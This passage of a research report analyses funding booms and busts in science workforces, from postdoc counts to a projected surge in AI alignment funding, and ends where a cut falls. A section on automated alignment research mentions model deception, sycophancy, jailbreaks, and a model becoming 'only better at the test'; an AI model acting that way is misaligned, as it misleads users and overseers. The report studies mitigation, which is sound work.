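Ginther and Rosenbloom report that postdoc numbers peaked at 68,500 in 2019, dipped, and partly recovered to 65,850 in 2023. The official count for 2019 is lower, at 66,247. Their 2025 draft also gives two growth rates for biomedical postdocs after 2000, 134 per cent in ten years and about 30 per cent. The second is much closer to the figures in NCSES's *Postdoctoral appointees in science broad fields*, which show an increase between 2000 and 2010 of 30 per cent in the biological and biomedical sciences, or 38 per cent with health fields included. The 134 per cent figure may come from misreading an index that started at 100 and reached about 134.

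| Year | Postdocs in all fields | In biological and biomedical sciences |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 43,115 | 16,734 |
| 2003 | 46,728 | 18,625 |
| 2009 | 57,805 | 20,159 |
| 2010 | 63,439 | 21,726 |
| 2013 | 61,942 | 19,330 |
| 2019 | 66,247 | 21,847 |
| 2022 | 62,750 | 19,585 |
| 2024 | 69,877 | 20,234 |

The 2010 figures reflect the improved survey. From 2017 the biological column includes neuroscience, so its 2013 and 2019 figures are not comparable.

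In the 2026 version of their paper, Ginther and Rosenbloom argue that the United States may have reached "peak postdoc", but their data end in 2023. In 2024 the number of postdocs rose by 6.1 per cent to a record 69,877, according to NCSES's *Postdoctoral Appointments Rise While Graduate Enrollment Slows* (2026).

The surplus of postdocs in biology has probably eased, even though the total number of postdocs has grown since 2019. Engineering and health fields accounted for two-thirds of that growth, and there were still 7 per cent fewer biological and biomedical postdocs in 2024 than in 2019. The number of faculty has risen slightly, so fewer postdocs are competing for each professorship in biology. The surplus is unlikely to have ended, however, because the number of new doctorates has grown faster than the number of faculty.

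The forecast of a peak may still prove right for another reason. Ginther and Rosenbloom expect cuts in federal research funding and tighter immigration rules to reduce the number of postdocs, and the 2024 count came before the cuts they describe in 2025. The federal government was the main source of support for 48 per cent of postdocs in 2024, and NCSES's *Detailed primary source of federal support for postdoctoral appointees* lists 19,413 who depended mainly on NIH. Temporary visa holders made up 58 per cent of all postdocs, or 40,746 people. The total would fall back to its 2019 level if NIH supported 19 per cent fewer postdocs, or if 9 per cent of those on temporary visas left and nobody replaced them.

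A fall of that kind would remove places while the number of people trained to fill them kept growing, whereas after 2010 the queue shortened because graduates chose other work. About 51,300 students began full-time doctorates in science, engineering and health in 2024, compared with 41,200 in 2020, when the pandemic kept many foreign students away. Most of the 2024 entrants will graduate around 2030, whatever happens to research budgets.

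## What would a sudden alignment budget do to pay and to jobs?

A sudden public budget for alignment research would probably push up experienced researchers' pay within a year, then bring in beginners faster than the space race or the NIH doubling did. Training a new biomedical investigator takes a decade, but people who already know machine learning, the technique behind today's AI systems, can retrain for alignment work in months. If the money stopped, most of them could go back to the AI industry, so the bust should be milder than the one in physics unless the industry was shrinking at the same time. No government has tried this yet, so the best evidence comes from a surge in private donations already under way and from comparisons with the fields in earlier booms.

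### Researchers and donors

No official survey counts alignment researchers. The closest estimates cover technical AI safety, which also includes work such as protecting AI models against misuse. One estimate put the number of full-time technical workers worldwide at about 600 in 2025, twice the 300 estimated for 2022. It put another 500 people in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The 2025 estimate relied on staff pages, LinkedIn and publications, and it probably misses people inside the large AI companies. Doubling in three years is growth of 26 per cent a year. A curve fitted to the 2025 data gives 21 per cent, but it assumes that every organisation had as many staff when it was founded as it has now, which understates past growth.

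Donors' budgets have grown much faster than that. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists what the main philanthropic funders gave in 2025 and what they are likely to give in 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1,000m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
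| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |
| Smaller funders | about $20m | about $30m |
| Total | about $550m | about $1,800m |

The total more than triples in a year. Many of these figures are guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give through one another. The Longview figure, for example, is double the increase in its published total over the first half of 2026. The money also pays for policy work, training programmes and events, so not all of it reaches researchers. Even so, funding is growing several times as fast as the workforce, which fits the definition of a funding surge.

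The surge also depends on very few people. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total, and most of its money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The *AI safety funder bulletin* found that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for years, and that AI's new prominence had not yet brought in many new donors.

Far more money may follow. The Next Web reported in September 2026 on an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and the founders and employees of Anthropic together hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, modelled how much of this might reach AI safety. Under the paper's strict definition, the field received $220 million in 2025. In the central scenario, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders can turn their shares into cash in 2028, and annual funding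 rises from $410 million in 2027 to $6.84 billion that year.

Chuzeville assumed that the field could use only $920 million of that effectively in 2028 and would not absorb the full amount until 2033, by which time about $20 billion would have had to wait or go elsewhere. This is a scenario, not a forecast, and even its slow absorption may be optimistic. Usable spending would have to grow by about 50 per cent a year to rise from $920 million to $6.84 billion in five years. At 25 per cent a year, close to the recent growth in staff, it would reach that level in 2037.

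### What governments have offered

Public money is small by comparison. Britain's October 2026 budget included an extra £120 million ($161 million) for the AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful AI models before release, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the institute spent all of it on staff at £200,000 each a year, it could employ 150 people for four years. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists another £40 million for a unit to investigate rogue AI agents.

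The institute also leads an international fund for alignment research. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects that will each receive up to $165,000 a year. That will barely pay for one experienced researcher, so a university is likely to spend it on students and postdocs.

The United States has put much more money into using AI for science than into making AI safe. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes awards from more than 15 agencies. The Genesis Mission could make alignment researchers scarcer, because it needs many of the same machine-learning skills. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported that total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. The Federation of American Scientists'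 *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* calls the funding of the government's existing centre for testing AI "precarious".

Several writers want something much bigger. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* gives the cost of the original as $24 billion in today's money. An opinion article in the Las Vegas Review-Journal asks for a similar project, with massively more funding for neglected approaches to alignment. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, estimates that the Manhattan and Apollo programmes each cost about 0.4 per cent of American national output a year, or about $100 billion a year today.

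At $200,000 a person, $100 billion would employ 500,000 people for a year. Apollo employed 433,000 at its peak, but most of them worked in industry, building and testing hardware. Alignment has about 600 researchers, so most of a budget that size would have to buy computers. The Foundation for American Innovation argued for that kind of spending, saying the government should pay to train AI models that have no obvious commercial use but would teach researchers something.

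### Places, pay and mentors

Newcomers usually enter the field through short fellowships. The best-known is MATS, which pairs them with established researchers. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) reports 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026 and about 120 offers, or about 18 applicants per offer. Applications rose 71 per cent from the previous cohort's 1,296. MATS began reviewing applications centrally for the summer cohort, which may have made applying easier, but the cobweb model predicts a jump of this size in a year of rising budgets.

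The programmes are short. The summer course ran for 12 weeks, according to MATS, and the autumn one lasts 10. Fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which about 80 per cent of recent applicants got, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. Pivotal, a London fellowship, lasts nine weeks and offers an extension of up to six months, for which about 90 per cent are accepted. Most newcomers therefore finish within 15 months of starting.

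MATS fellows earn about as much as new postdocs. MATS says its autumn stipend is $5,000 a month, equivalent to $60,000 a year, compared with the $62,652 that NIH set for first-year postdocs in 2025. MATS also covers housing and meals. Fellows' later pay depends heavily on their employer. AI companies pay experienced researchers several hundred thousand dollars a year, usually with shares as well. Non-profits tend to pay less than companies and more than universities.

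Governments find it hardest to compete for experienced staff. Pay on the ordinary American civil service scale stops a little below $200,000. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, Mahmood (2026) blames pay caps, slow hiring and rules that make officials sell their investments. Those rules are especially costly for someone who holds shares in an AI company. According to The Next Web, Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, told the news site Semafor that state AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain had struggled to keep staff.

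Experienced people are the scarcest resource. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said that each senior researcher could supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffered, so organisations with money to spare still hired only people who needed little supervision. Some larger organisations had room for more staff but could not get approval for the posts.

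MATS has had no such trouble finding mentors for its fellows. About 100 mentors took part in summer 2026, and the previous winter it turned away nearly three-quarters of those who applied to mentor. But guiding one fellow for 12 weeks is much less work than managing a junior colleague for years. The shortage is mainly of people who can manage junior colleagues, and a larger training programme does little to relieve it quickly.

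### An illustrative surge

This example uses round numbers to show the mechanism. Suppose the field employs 1,000 alignment researchers at $200,000 a year each, for a total payroll of $200 million. A government triples that to $600 million a year, and laboratories spend all of it on researchers. Average pay is then $600 million divided by the number of researchers.

| Researchers | Average pay with $600m | Average pay with $200m |
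|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $600,000 | $200,000 |
| 2,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| 3,000 | $200,000 | $67,000 |

If no newcomers enter the field, laboratories bid against one another for the same 1,000 people, and pay could reach $600,000. If 1,000 machine-learning researchers switch to alignment at once, pay reaches only $300,000. Once the field has 3,000 researchers, pay is back at $200,000 and all the extra money goes to extra work.

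The supply elasticity determines how far along this path the field gets. If the whole payroll is spent, pay is multiplied by

3^(1 / (1 + ε))

Lynn and colleagues estimated supply elasticities of 2.4 and 5.7 for petroleum engineers over a decade. At 2.4, pay would settle at about $276,000 and the field would grow to about 2,170 people, compared with about $236,000 and 2,550 people at 5.7. First-year pay would be well above both levels because few people could have switched by then.

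Now suppose the budget returns to $200 million when the field has 3,000 researchers. Either 2,000 of them leave or average pay falls to about $67,000, close to what a postdoc earns. The same budget was enough before because the field had only 1,000 researchers.

A budget that stays at $600 million can still leave newcomers without jobs. If the field grows from 1,000 to 3,000 researchers in four years by adding 500 a year, and 10 per cent of researchers leave annually, it needs 600 recruits in the first year and 750 in the fourth. In the fifth year it needs only 300, to replace those who leave. Recruitment falls by 60 per cent even though the budget has not been cut. This accelerator effect would be stronger if the field grew by a steady percentage, because it would then need about 950 recruits in the fourth year.

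Grants could make the jump much sharper. If the agency awards four-year grants and triples its budget in a single year, earlier grants take up $150 million of the $600 million, leaving $450 million for new ones, compared with $50 million a year before the surge. In each of the next three years, earlier grants take up $550 million, so new applicants again compete for $50 million. Someone who started retraining when the big round was announced would probably miss it and have to wait until the fifth year for the next large one.

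Several things would keep pay below $600,000. Alignment research uses a lot of computing, and the autumn MATS fellowship provides $8,000 a month for computing and a $5,000 monthly stipend. If a government divided its extra $400 million in the same way, about $154 million would go to pay, enough to raise the pay of 1,000 researchers to at most about $354,000 each. Civil service rules would prevent a government agency from paying even that much, so it would leave posts vacant, as in a dynamic shortage, or pass the money to outside laboratories that could pay more. Donors can also wait, and Chuzeville's backlog is based on the assumption that they would.

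### Does short training prevent the cycle?

Because retraining is quick, the shortage should end sooner and a surplus should be less painful. Someone who starts a fellowship in the first year of a surge can be working by the second, while the money is still there. In biomedicine, by contrast, students who entered at the start of the NIH doubling graduated after it had ended.

A short course also gives people a good reason to join even if they expect the surge to fade. A pay gain that fades by a fifth a year is worth about five times as much to someone who trains for one year as to someone who trains for seven. Newcomers do not have to predict a government's budget ten years ahead, and if they guess wrong they lose a year.

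However, months of training are enough only for junior work. Organisations told MATS that even three-month projects were often too short to show whether a fellow could work independently or only under close supervision. They most valued *research taste*, the ability to pick promising problems and judge how to tackle them, and found it the hardest skill to teach. Nobody has measured how long it takes to acquire, but it is probably closer to years than months.

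The number of mentors could then limit how fast the field grows. Suppose that 200 of the scenario's 1,000 researchers can train newcomers, and each takes on two a year. Each year the field gains 400 people and loses 10 per cent of its researchers. After four years it has about 2,030 researchers instead of 3,000, and if the $600 million is all spent, average pay is still about $295,000. Some newcomers would become mentors in that time, but some existing mentors would leave, and higher pay might persuade others to teach less and do more of their own research.

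The same mentors could train far too many people once growth stops. The summer MATS cohort had 1.2 fellows per mentor, so a mentor who takes part once a year for ten years trains 12 people. Larson and colleagues estimate that an engineering professor trains about 7.8 new PhDs over a career. Short training reduces the delay that causes a cobweb cycle, but it also lets each senior person train more successors.

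The length of the lag in alignment also depends partly on who receives the money. The long lag could return if a government spent its alignment budget through ordinary university research grants. Those grants would mostly fund doctoral students, and a student who began in 2027 would graduate in about 2032.

### Leaving for industry

Physicists who lost their posts in the 1970s had to look for work in other sciences, whereas alignment researchers who can train and test AI models have skills that a much larger industry wants. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted about 1.6 million advertisements for AI development jobs in the United States between January 2010 and February 2026, or about 100,000 a year. The 2,000 people who would have to leave the field in the scenario equal 2 per cent of that yearly figure. Several advertisements may describe one job, and many ask for different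 skills, but this job market is clearly large compared with the alignment field.

That market also sets a floor under pay. Suppose researchers in the scenario would stay in alignment for as little as $160,000, because they care about the work, but would leave for industry if paid less. When the budget falls to $200 million, pay drops to $160,000 rather than $67,000. The field can afford 1,250 people at that rate, so 1,750 leave. The floor protects researchers' incomes but makes the field shrink faster than it would if they had nowhere else to go.

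A funder may care more about the second effect than the first. Some people who go into industry will use what they have learned to work on making AI more powerful. Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, looked at over 600 alumni of nine fellowships and found that roughly 4.5 per cent, or about 30 people, were working at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. That share is small, but funding was rising at the time, and the share would probably be larger if funding fell.

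The main weakness of industry as an outlet for researchers is that it may cut hiring just when safety funding falls. In Chuzeville's model, the money for AI safety comes from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. If investors lost faith in AI, those shares would fall, the companies would hire less, and their own safety teams would be at risk. Similarly, several sources of demand for American engineers fell together around 1970. Public money could help reduce this risk, since a government's budget does not depend on the price of AI companies, but the fall in federal research funding planned for 2027 suggests that public money has risks of its own.

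People in policy and advocacy, who make up nearly half of the estimated 1,100 people in the field, have less protection because knowledge of how Congress regulates AI is worth less to a software company than the ability to train a model.

### What companies would do

Companies could respond to a public alignment budget by hiring more safety researchers or fewer, and there are good arguments for both.

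AI companies might hire more because publicly funded fellowships would train people they want at no cost to them. Anthropic says that more than 40 per cent of the first group in its own fellowship programme later joined the company full time. Public institutes that test AI models also find problems that companies then have to fix. Moretti and colleagues found that military research funding led industries to spend more on research themselves. Alignment funding might have a similar effect, although alignment research brings a company less obvious profit than a better engine does.

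Companies might instead hire fewer researchers, because the government was doing the work or because they could not match its pay. Suppose half of the scenario's 1,000 researchers work for companies with a combined payroll of $100 million, and the government spends its additional $400 million outside those companies. If pay rises to $600,000 everywhere and the companies keep their payroll fixed, they can afford only 167 researchers. The other 333 move to public laboratories, which grow from 500 researchers to 833, while the field as a whole stays at 1,000.

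Leading AI companies would probably match the offers to keep those people, since 500 salaries are a small part of what they spend, so charities without a grant would lose staff instead. A charity with a $10 million payroll can employ 50 researchers at $200,000 but only 33 at $300,000.

Some advocates of a large public programme regard this competition as a benefit. *Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment* proposes an institute with hundreds to thousands of staff that would draw top researchers away from AI companies with competitive wages, slowing risky work there. Losing 1,000 ordinary engineers would not much slow an industry that places about 100,000 job advertisements a year. Losing a few dozen leading researchers might, but companies would bid hardest for them.

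For now, people seem to move from public institutes to companies. While governments cap pay, a public institute is likely to train people whom companies then hire. That could still be a good use of public money if those people work on safety, and it would prevent a surplus from building up in public posts for as long as the companies kept hiring.

### Automated alignment researchers

Alignment also differs from physics and biomedicine in that the systems it studies can increasingly do the research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested this on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

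AI agents proposed training methods and data intended to reduce each failure without making the model much less capable. The best methods reduced the failures significantly. They also worked on a benchmark not used to develop them, in long conversations designed to expose problems, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. Giving the agents human ideas as a starting point did not improve their results.

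The comparison favours the agents in some respects. Each researcher had one attempt and one working day, while the study reports the best of the agents' methods. The agents also worked on failures that public benchmarks already measure. Much of alignment research is about failures that nobody yet knows how to measure, so agents would have no score to improve. The study's claim covers only well-characterised failures. At the scenario's $200,000 a year, eight hours of a researcher's time costs about $800, so agents save money only if their computing is cheap or their methods are much better.

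Still, it is bad news for junior researchers, who run many of the experiments on known problems. Before this study appeared, the organisations MATS interviewed expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, that is, between late 2027 and late 2030. A government that announced a big programme in 2027 could therefore attract thousands of people into jobs that start to disappear as they arrive.

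Suppose the scenario's 3,000 researchers are 600 seniors with four juniors each, and AI agents let each senior do the same work with two. The field would then need 1,800 people, and 1,200 juniors would lose their jobs. This would be a new kind of bust, because neither a budget cut nor the end of growth would have caused it.

But if the money saved paid for another 600 seniors with two juniors each, every junior would keep a job and the field would need 3,600 people. Interviewees told MATS that experienced engineers get much more out of AI tools than beginners, who tend to accept bad code that someone else later has to rewrite. On that evidence, automation makes senior people more valuable, and the shortage of them would worsen before it eased. If the field stopped hiring juniors, it would also have nobody to promote to senior roles.

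The study weakens this argument without refuting it. If human ideas do not improve the agents' methods, agents may not need experienced researchers to guide them on problems of this kind. Researchers would still have to choose the problems, build the tests, and decide whether a method that scores well has made the model safer or only better at the test. Agents may learn to do this work too, which would reduce demand for senior researchers. The most likely early result is that senior researchers' pay rises while beginners find it harder to get a first job. An average salary for the whole field would hide this difference.

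### Signs that a surplus is forming

The number of people finishing fellowships is already hard to reconcile with the size of the field. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were due to complete AI safety fellowships in 2026. A field of 1,100 people that grows by 25 per cent and loses 10 per cent in a year needs about 385 recruits. Even if it doubled in a year, it would need only about 1,200. According to MATS, 75 per cent of its pre-2026 fellows now work in the field. If that were true of every programme, the 2026 fellowships would supply at least 1,500 recruits.

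The mismatch has several possible explanations. The field may be much larger than the estimate, some people complete more than one fellowship, and graduates of less selective or part-time programmes may seldom look for jobs in the field. Or a surplus of junior researchers may be forming. To tell whether it is, we would need to know what share of all fellows, not only those from the most selective programmes, have a permanent research job a year later.

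Existing figures for how many fellowship alumni stay in AI safety are too high. Clay found that about 80 per cent were still working in the field, but the sample included only people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, who are probably more likely to have stayed. Clay also judged by eye who counted as working in the field. The share MATS reports fell from about 80 per cent in an earlier announcement to 75 per cent. The two MATS figures describe the field slightly differently, so this is only weak evidence that fewer alumni are staying, but another fall would be worth taking seriously.

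Repeat fellowships are another sign to watch, because they resemble the extended postdocs of the 1970s. Clay found that 11 per cent of fellows did another fellowship afterwards, with 7 per cent doing so at MATS and 20 per cent at the ERA fellowship. Some people need six months of training rather than three, so we can't infer much from the level alone. A rising share, especially at MATS, would suggest that people were waiting for jobs.

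Extending the training can hide the same queue, because people waiting for jobs still have stipends and look employed. If 2,000 people a year train for three months each, about 500 are in training at any time. If they stay for nine months, there are 1,500, more than the estimated number of staff in the whole field. Funders should therefore count how long people stay on stipends as well as how many get them.

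Applicants per place is a poor indicator of whether there are too many juniors. It rises in a boom, when the field is attractive, and it would also rise in a bust if unemployed fellows applied again. Comparing juniors' pay with that of machine-learning engineers of the same age would be more reliable. If alignment juniors' pay fell behind while budgets were still growing, the field would have too many juniors.

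The earliest warning would come from comparing funders' plans with training programmes' plans. According to MATS's job advertisement *Recruiting Lead*, the organisation aims to double in size by filling more than 40 posts within a year, and it has moved from two cohorts a year to three. That growth makes sense while donors' budgets are tripling. If those budgets then levelled off, programmes would need to shrink quickly, which university departments did not do in the 1960s and 2000s. In the scenario, a training system that kept producing 750 researchers a year after growth stopped would produce 450 more each year than the field needed.

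## How can a funder expand a field without a later surplus?

To limit a later surplus, a funder can train fewer people, end growth gradually, or make it easier for scientists to leave for other work. Few funders have planned for the end of a surge, so much of the evidence for these measures comes from years without one.

### A pace the field can keep up

Freeman and Van Reenen advised governments to choose what share of national output to spend on research and move towards it smoothly, instead of aiming to double the budget. Smooth growth can still draw in too many people, as in the earlier accelerator example, where recruitment fell by 49 per cent after a ten-year doubling. To avoid any fall, a field must never recruit more people in a year than it will need to recruit each year at its final size.

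For the hypothetical field that grows from 10,000 scientists to 20,000 and loses 5 per cent a year, the limit is 1,000 recruits a year. If it recruits 1,000 from the first year onwards,

stock after t years = 20,000 − 10,000 × 0.95^t

The field then has about 14,000 scientists after ten years and takes 13.5 years to get halfway to its target. If it recruits 1,500 a year instead, it reaches 20,000 in the same time, but recruitment then falls by a third. Fields with higher attrition can grow faster without a later fall in recruitment. At 10 per cent attrition, they get halfway in 6.6 years.

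Under this approach, training places rise once and stay there, which suits universities that find it hard to shrink. Because students take years to qualify, the funder should pay for the extra places first and raise research grants when the students graduate. This works only if the funder later raises the grants, and a slow plan has to survive more annual budgets than a fast one.

### The American plan to double physical-science budgets

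In 2006 President George W. Bush proposed doubling the combined budgets of the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy's Office of Science and the National Institute of Standards and Technology over ten years, or about 7.2 per cent growth a year. The Congressional Research Service's *An Analysis of Efforts to Double Federal Funding for Physical Sciences* (2015) tracks what happened. Some supporters of the plan worried about repeating the NIH boom and bust, including John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, who argued for spreading the increase over ten years for that reason.

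Congress endorsed the plan in 2007, at a pace that would have doubled the money in seven years, and again in 2010, at a pace that would have doubled it in about 11 years. Both laws only authorised the spending. Congress has to provide the money in separate appropriations acts, and it provided less than it had authorised.

| Year | Authorised ($bn) | Provided ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 (starting point) | | 9.8 |
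| 2008 | 11.8 | 10.8 |
| 2010 | 14.6 | 12.4 |
| 2013 | 15.1 | 12.1 |

By 2015 the three budgets had grown by 33.3 per cent in nine years, and at that pace they would take more than 21 years to double. After inflation they grew by 1.7 per cent a year, compared with 6.1 per cent a year in the decade before the plan. From 2006 to 2013, spending on basic research in the physical sciences and engineering grew by 4.9 per cent a year at agencies outside the doubling plan and by 3.6 per cent at those in it. Part of that gap may come from a change in how NASA classified its spending on the International Space Station.

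The Congressional Research Service attributes the shortfall partly to pressure on the federal budget and competing demands for money. The economy had slowed, and Congress was trying to reduce the deficit. President Obama first extended the plan to 11 years and then stopped mentioning a doubling. By 2015 some members of Congress were asking for "sustained, predictable" funding instead, but that has not happened either. *Comments to OMB Regarding Its Proposed Rule to Revise the Guidance* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, reports that the administration's 2027 budget request would cut the National Science Foundation to $3.9 billion. That is about 30 per cent less than it received in 2006, even before adjusting for inflation.

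If a government has a 90 per cent chance each year of keeping to its plan, a five-year plan has a 59 per cent chance of completion and a ten-year plan 35 per cent. Congress finished the five-year doubling of the NIH budget, helped by federal budget surpluses in the early years. These odds give supporters of research a good political reason to take the money quickly, even if slow growth would be more efficient. But abandoning a slow expansion probably does less harm to careers, because fewer students have enrolled in response to it.

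### Paying for grants in advance

A government can't bind its successors, but an agency can use this year's money for later research by paying for a whole grant at the start instead of in yearly instalments. Suppose the alignment budget in the earlier scenario rises from $200 million to $600 million for four years and then returns to $200 million, and every grant lasts four years. The table shows how much research the grants pay for in each year.

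| Year | Budget ($m) | Research, grants paid yearly ($m) | Research, grants paid in advance ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 600 | 263 |
| 2 | 600 | 600 | 338 |
| 3 | 600 | 600 | 425 |
| 4 | 600 | 600 | 525 |
| 5 | 200 | 200 | 463 |
| 6 | 200 | 200 | 388 |
| 7 | 200 | 200 | 300 |
| 8 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

With yearly payments, research triples at once and later falls by two-thirds in a single year. With payment in advance, research grows by 24 to 31 per cent a year during the surge and then declines over four years. The government spends the same amount each year either way. Payment in advance delays research, so laboratories do about a third less in the first four years. The agency also can't redirect the money if its priorities change.

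Switching to advance payment cuts new grants much more when the budget isn't growing. In the Rule of Four example, the 25 left after earlier grants would fully fund only a quarter of the usual number of new ones. NIH began to pay more of its grants this way while its budget was tight. Granted AI, a company that sells software to grant applicants, reports an estimate that the policy would eliminate 970 competing grants in the 2026 fiscal year. Once the switch is complete, a 10 per cent budget cut reduces new grants by 10 per cent instead of 40. A surge is a good time to switch, because the new money covers the transition.

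A foundation that controls its own budget can announce a taper in advance. The notice should be at least as long as training takes, so that nobody who enrolled before the announcement graduates after the money has gone. That is about 15 months for an alignment fellowship with an extension and nearly six years for a biomedical doctorate. The student teachers Zarkin studied responded to future demand when they could easily foresee it, which is some evidence that students would act on such an announcement.

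Research also suffers when money stops suddenly. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina et al., 2023) found that federal funding cuts reduced the number of high-quality publications, and that private money replaced only part of the lost funding.

### Bridge money

Freeman and Van Reenen proposed adding a "stabilization" payment to each grant, which universities would save in a fund to support researchers when budgets level off. In a modelled doubling of the NIH budget from $10 billion to $20 billion, a 3 per cent payment would have raised about $2.3 billion over the five years of growth. If costs then rose by 3 per cent a year while the budget stayed at $20 billion, the fund could cover the whole loss in purchasing power for two years and about a quarter of the loss in the third year. Laboratories would have had 3 per cent less to spend during the boom.

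They also suggested moving some of the money that companies receive through research tax credits into a fund that would steadily support basic research. They admitted that the results of both ideas were hard to assess.

*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) uses university records of who worked on each grant, linked to tax and earnings data, to measure how short funding gaps affect laboratory staff. It compares people in laboratories where an NIH renewal arrived more than 30 days late with those in laboratories whose funding continued. In laboratories with a single R01, the gap raised the share of people not working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or 40 per cent, which implies a rise from about 7.5 to 10.5 per cent. About half of these people seem to have left the country for good. Those who kept working in the United States earned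 20 per cent less.

The funding gaps hurt trainees most and had no effect on the jobs of faculty members or of people in laboratories with several grants. The funding was only delayed, so NIH still paid for the research but lost some of the people.

Based on the study, the Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* proposes that NIH keep funding investigators who have only one R01 for up to six months after the grant expires, and deduct the money from the renewal. For a laboratory that spends $400,000 a year, the full six months would cost NIH nothing extra if the grant is renewed and $200,000 if it isn't.

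Many universities already run bridge funds. *Bridge Funding for Grant Lapses*, from the CU Anschutz School of Medicine in Colorado, describes a programme that began in 2006, when cuts at NIH started to threaten research projects. Granted AI reports that in June 2026 Johns Hopkins University committed $60 million a year for two years to bridge funding.

The rules often leave out the people Tham and colleagues found most at risk. West Virginia University pays for technicians and postdocs but not student stipends. *Bridge Funding for Sponsored Programs* at NEOMED, a medical university in Ohio, accepts applications only from full-time, tenure-track faculty and excludes postdocs.

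Bridge money suits a laboratory that is likely to win its next grant. In a field that has grown too large, it mainly keeps more scientists waiting for grants, unless the funder offers it to give them time to finish a project and find another job.

### Fewer trainees per grant

Laboratories could give more of the work to staff scientists, experienced researchers who have permanent posts and don't run their own laboratories. If trainees fill 1,000 posts and stay four years each, 250 people leave every year and need work elsewhere, compared with 50 if staff scientists fill those posts and stay 20 years. In 2005, the National Academies called for programmes to support staff scientists.

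Staff scientists cost more than postdocs, so the $62.7 million that pays 1,000 first-year postdocs at NIH's 2025 rate would employ only about 660 staff scientists at $95,000 each. They may get more done than beginners, but there is little direct evidence on how much. They also make the field slower to adjust, because they leave less often and recruitment therefore falls further when growth stops. If the budget is cut, the people who lose their jobs are in their forties rather than their twenties.

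Permanent posts aren't always safe either. According to The Business Standard's *Hard times for PhD degrees in US*, an analysis in *Science* found that 14 federal research agencies lost a net 4,224 scientists and engineers with doctorates in 2025. Cummings (2026), in *Survey*, reports a poll of nearly 1,000 researchers in which more than a quarter of NIH-funded laboratories had laid off staff, though researchers with bad news may have been more likely to respond.

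A funder could also charge laboratories a fee for each postdoc. A fee of $10,000 a year would raise the cost of a first-year postdoc by 16 per cent, and a laboratory with $1 million for postdocs could afford about 14 instead of 16. Raising the stipend by $10,000 would cut the number of posts just as much, but it would also attract more applicants. If the fee applied to the 19,413 postdocs who depended mainly on NIH in 2024, it would bring in about $194 million a year, which could pay for a bridge fund. The fee would have to cover graduate students too, because laboratories took on more of them when postdocs became scarce after 2017. The fee would also leave fewer places for people who have already trained, so a funder should introduce it early in a surge.

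### Do fellowships produce fewer surplus scientists than grants?

A fellowship goes to the student, not the professor, so the student can change laboratories and the funder knows how many people it is training. With research grants, each professor decides how many students to hire. In *Federal Research Funding and STEM Education*, Cook, Ghose and Khmelnitskaya (2026) compared colleges, fields and years from 1971 to 2016 and estimated that federal research grants generate 27.4 per cent of the doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics at 200 American research universities.

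Cook and colleagues use the term "double dividend" because the same money pays for both discoveries and skilled workers. In a field that is about to stop growing, the extra workers are a liability. *The Production Rate and Employment of Ph.D. Astronomers* (2007) found that an extra $100 million of federal money for astronomy research led to 40 to 50 more doctorates about four years later. Nearly all the swings in funding came from NASA, whose astronomy budget more than doubled between 1982 and 1992.

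Fellowships increase the number of doctorates too. *Funding the U.S. Scientific Training Ecosystem*, by Shvadron and colleagues, covers nearly all American science and engineering doctorates since 1950. It uses differences in support between agencies and over time, and concludes that each extra government-funded trainee adds roughly one doctorate. Universities could offset this by spending less of their own money on students, but *How Would Universities Respond to Increased Federal Support for Graduate Students* found that they cut back only slightly.

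A funder can control the size of a field with fellowships, but only if it also limits the number of students paid from grants. Adding fellowships on top of ordinary grants makes the surplus larger.

An NIH task force recommended moving students from research assistantships, which professors' grants pay for, to fellowships and traineeships. Blume-Kohout and Adhikari (2016), in *Training the Scientific Workforce*, examined how this might affect biomedicine. More NIH fellowships and traineeships raised total enrolment, particularly of women, but students who had worked mainly as research assistants were more likely to take research jobs after graduating. *Illuminating systematic differences in no job offers for STEM doctoral recipients* puts the gap at 4.6 to 11 percentage points and suggests that professors put more effort into training assistants because their own work depends on them.

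The comparison may partly reflect the kind of student who wins a fellowship, since strong students have more choices outside research. For a funder worried about a surplus, the result has an upside, because people who move into other work don't compete for research jobs. A fellowship that requires regular work in a laboratory might keep more of the benefits of an assistantship.

### Better information and wider skills

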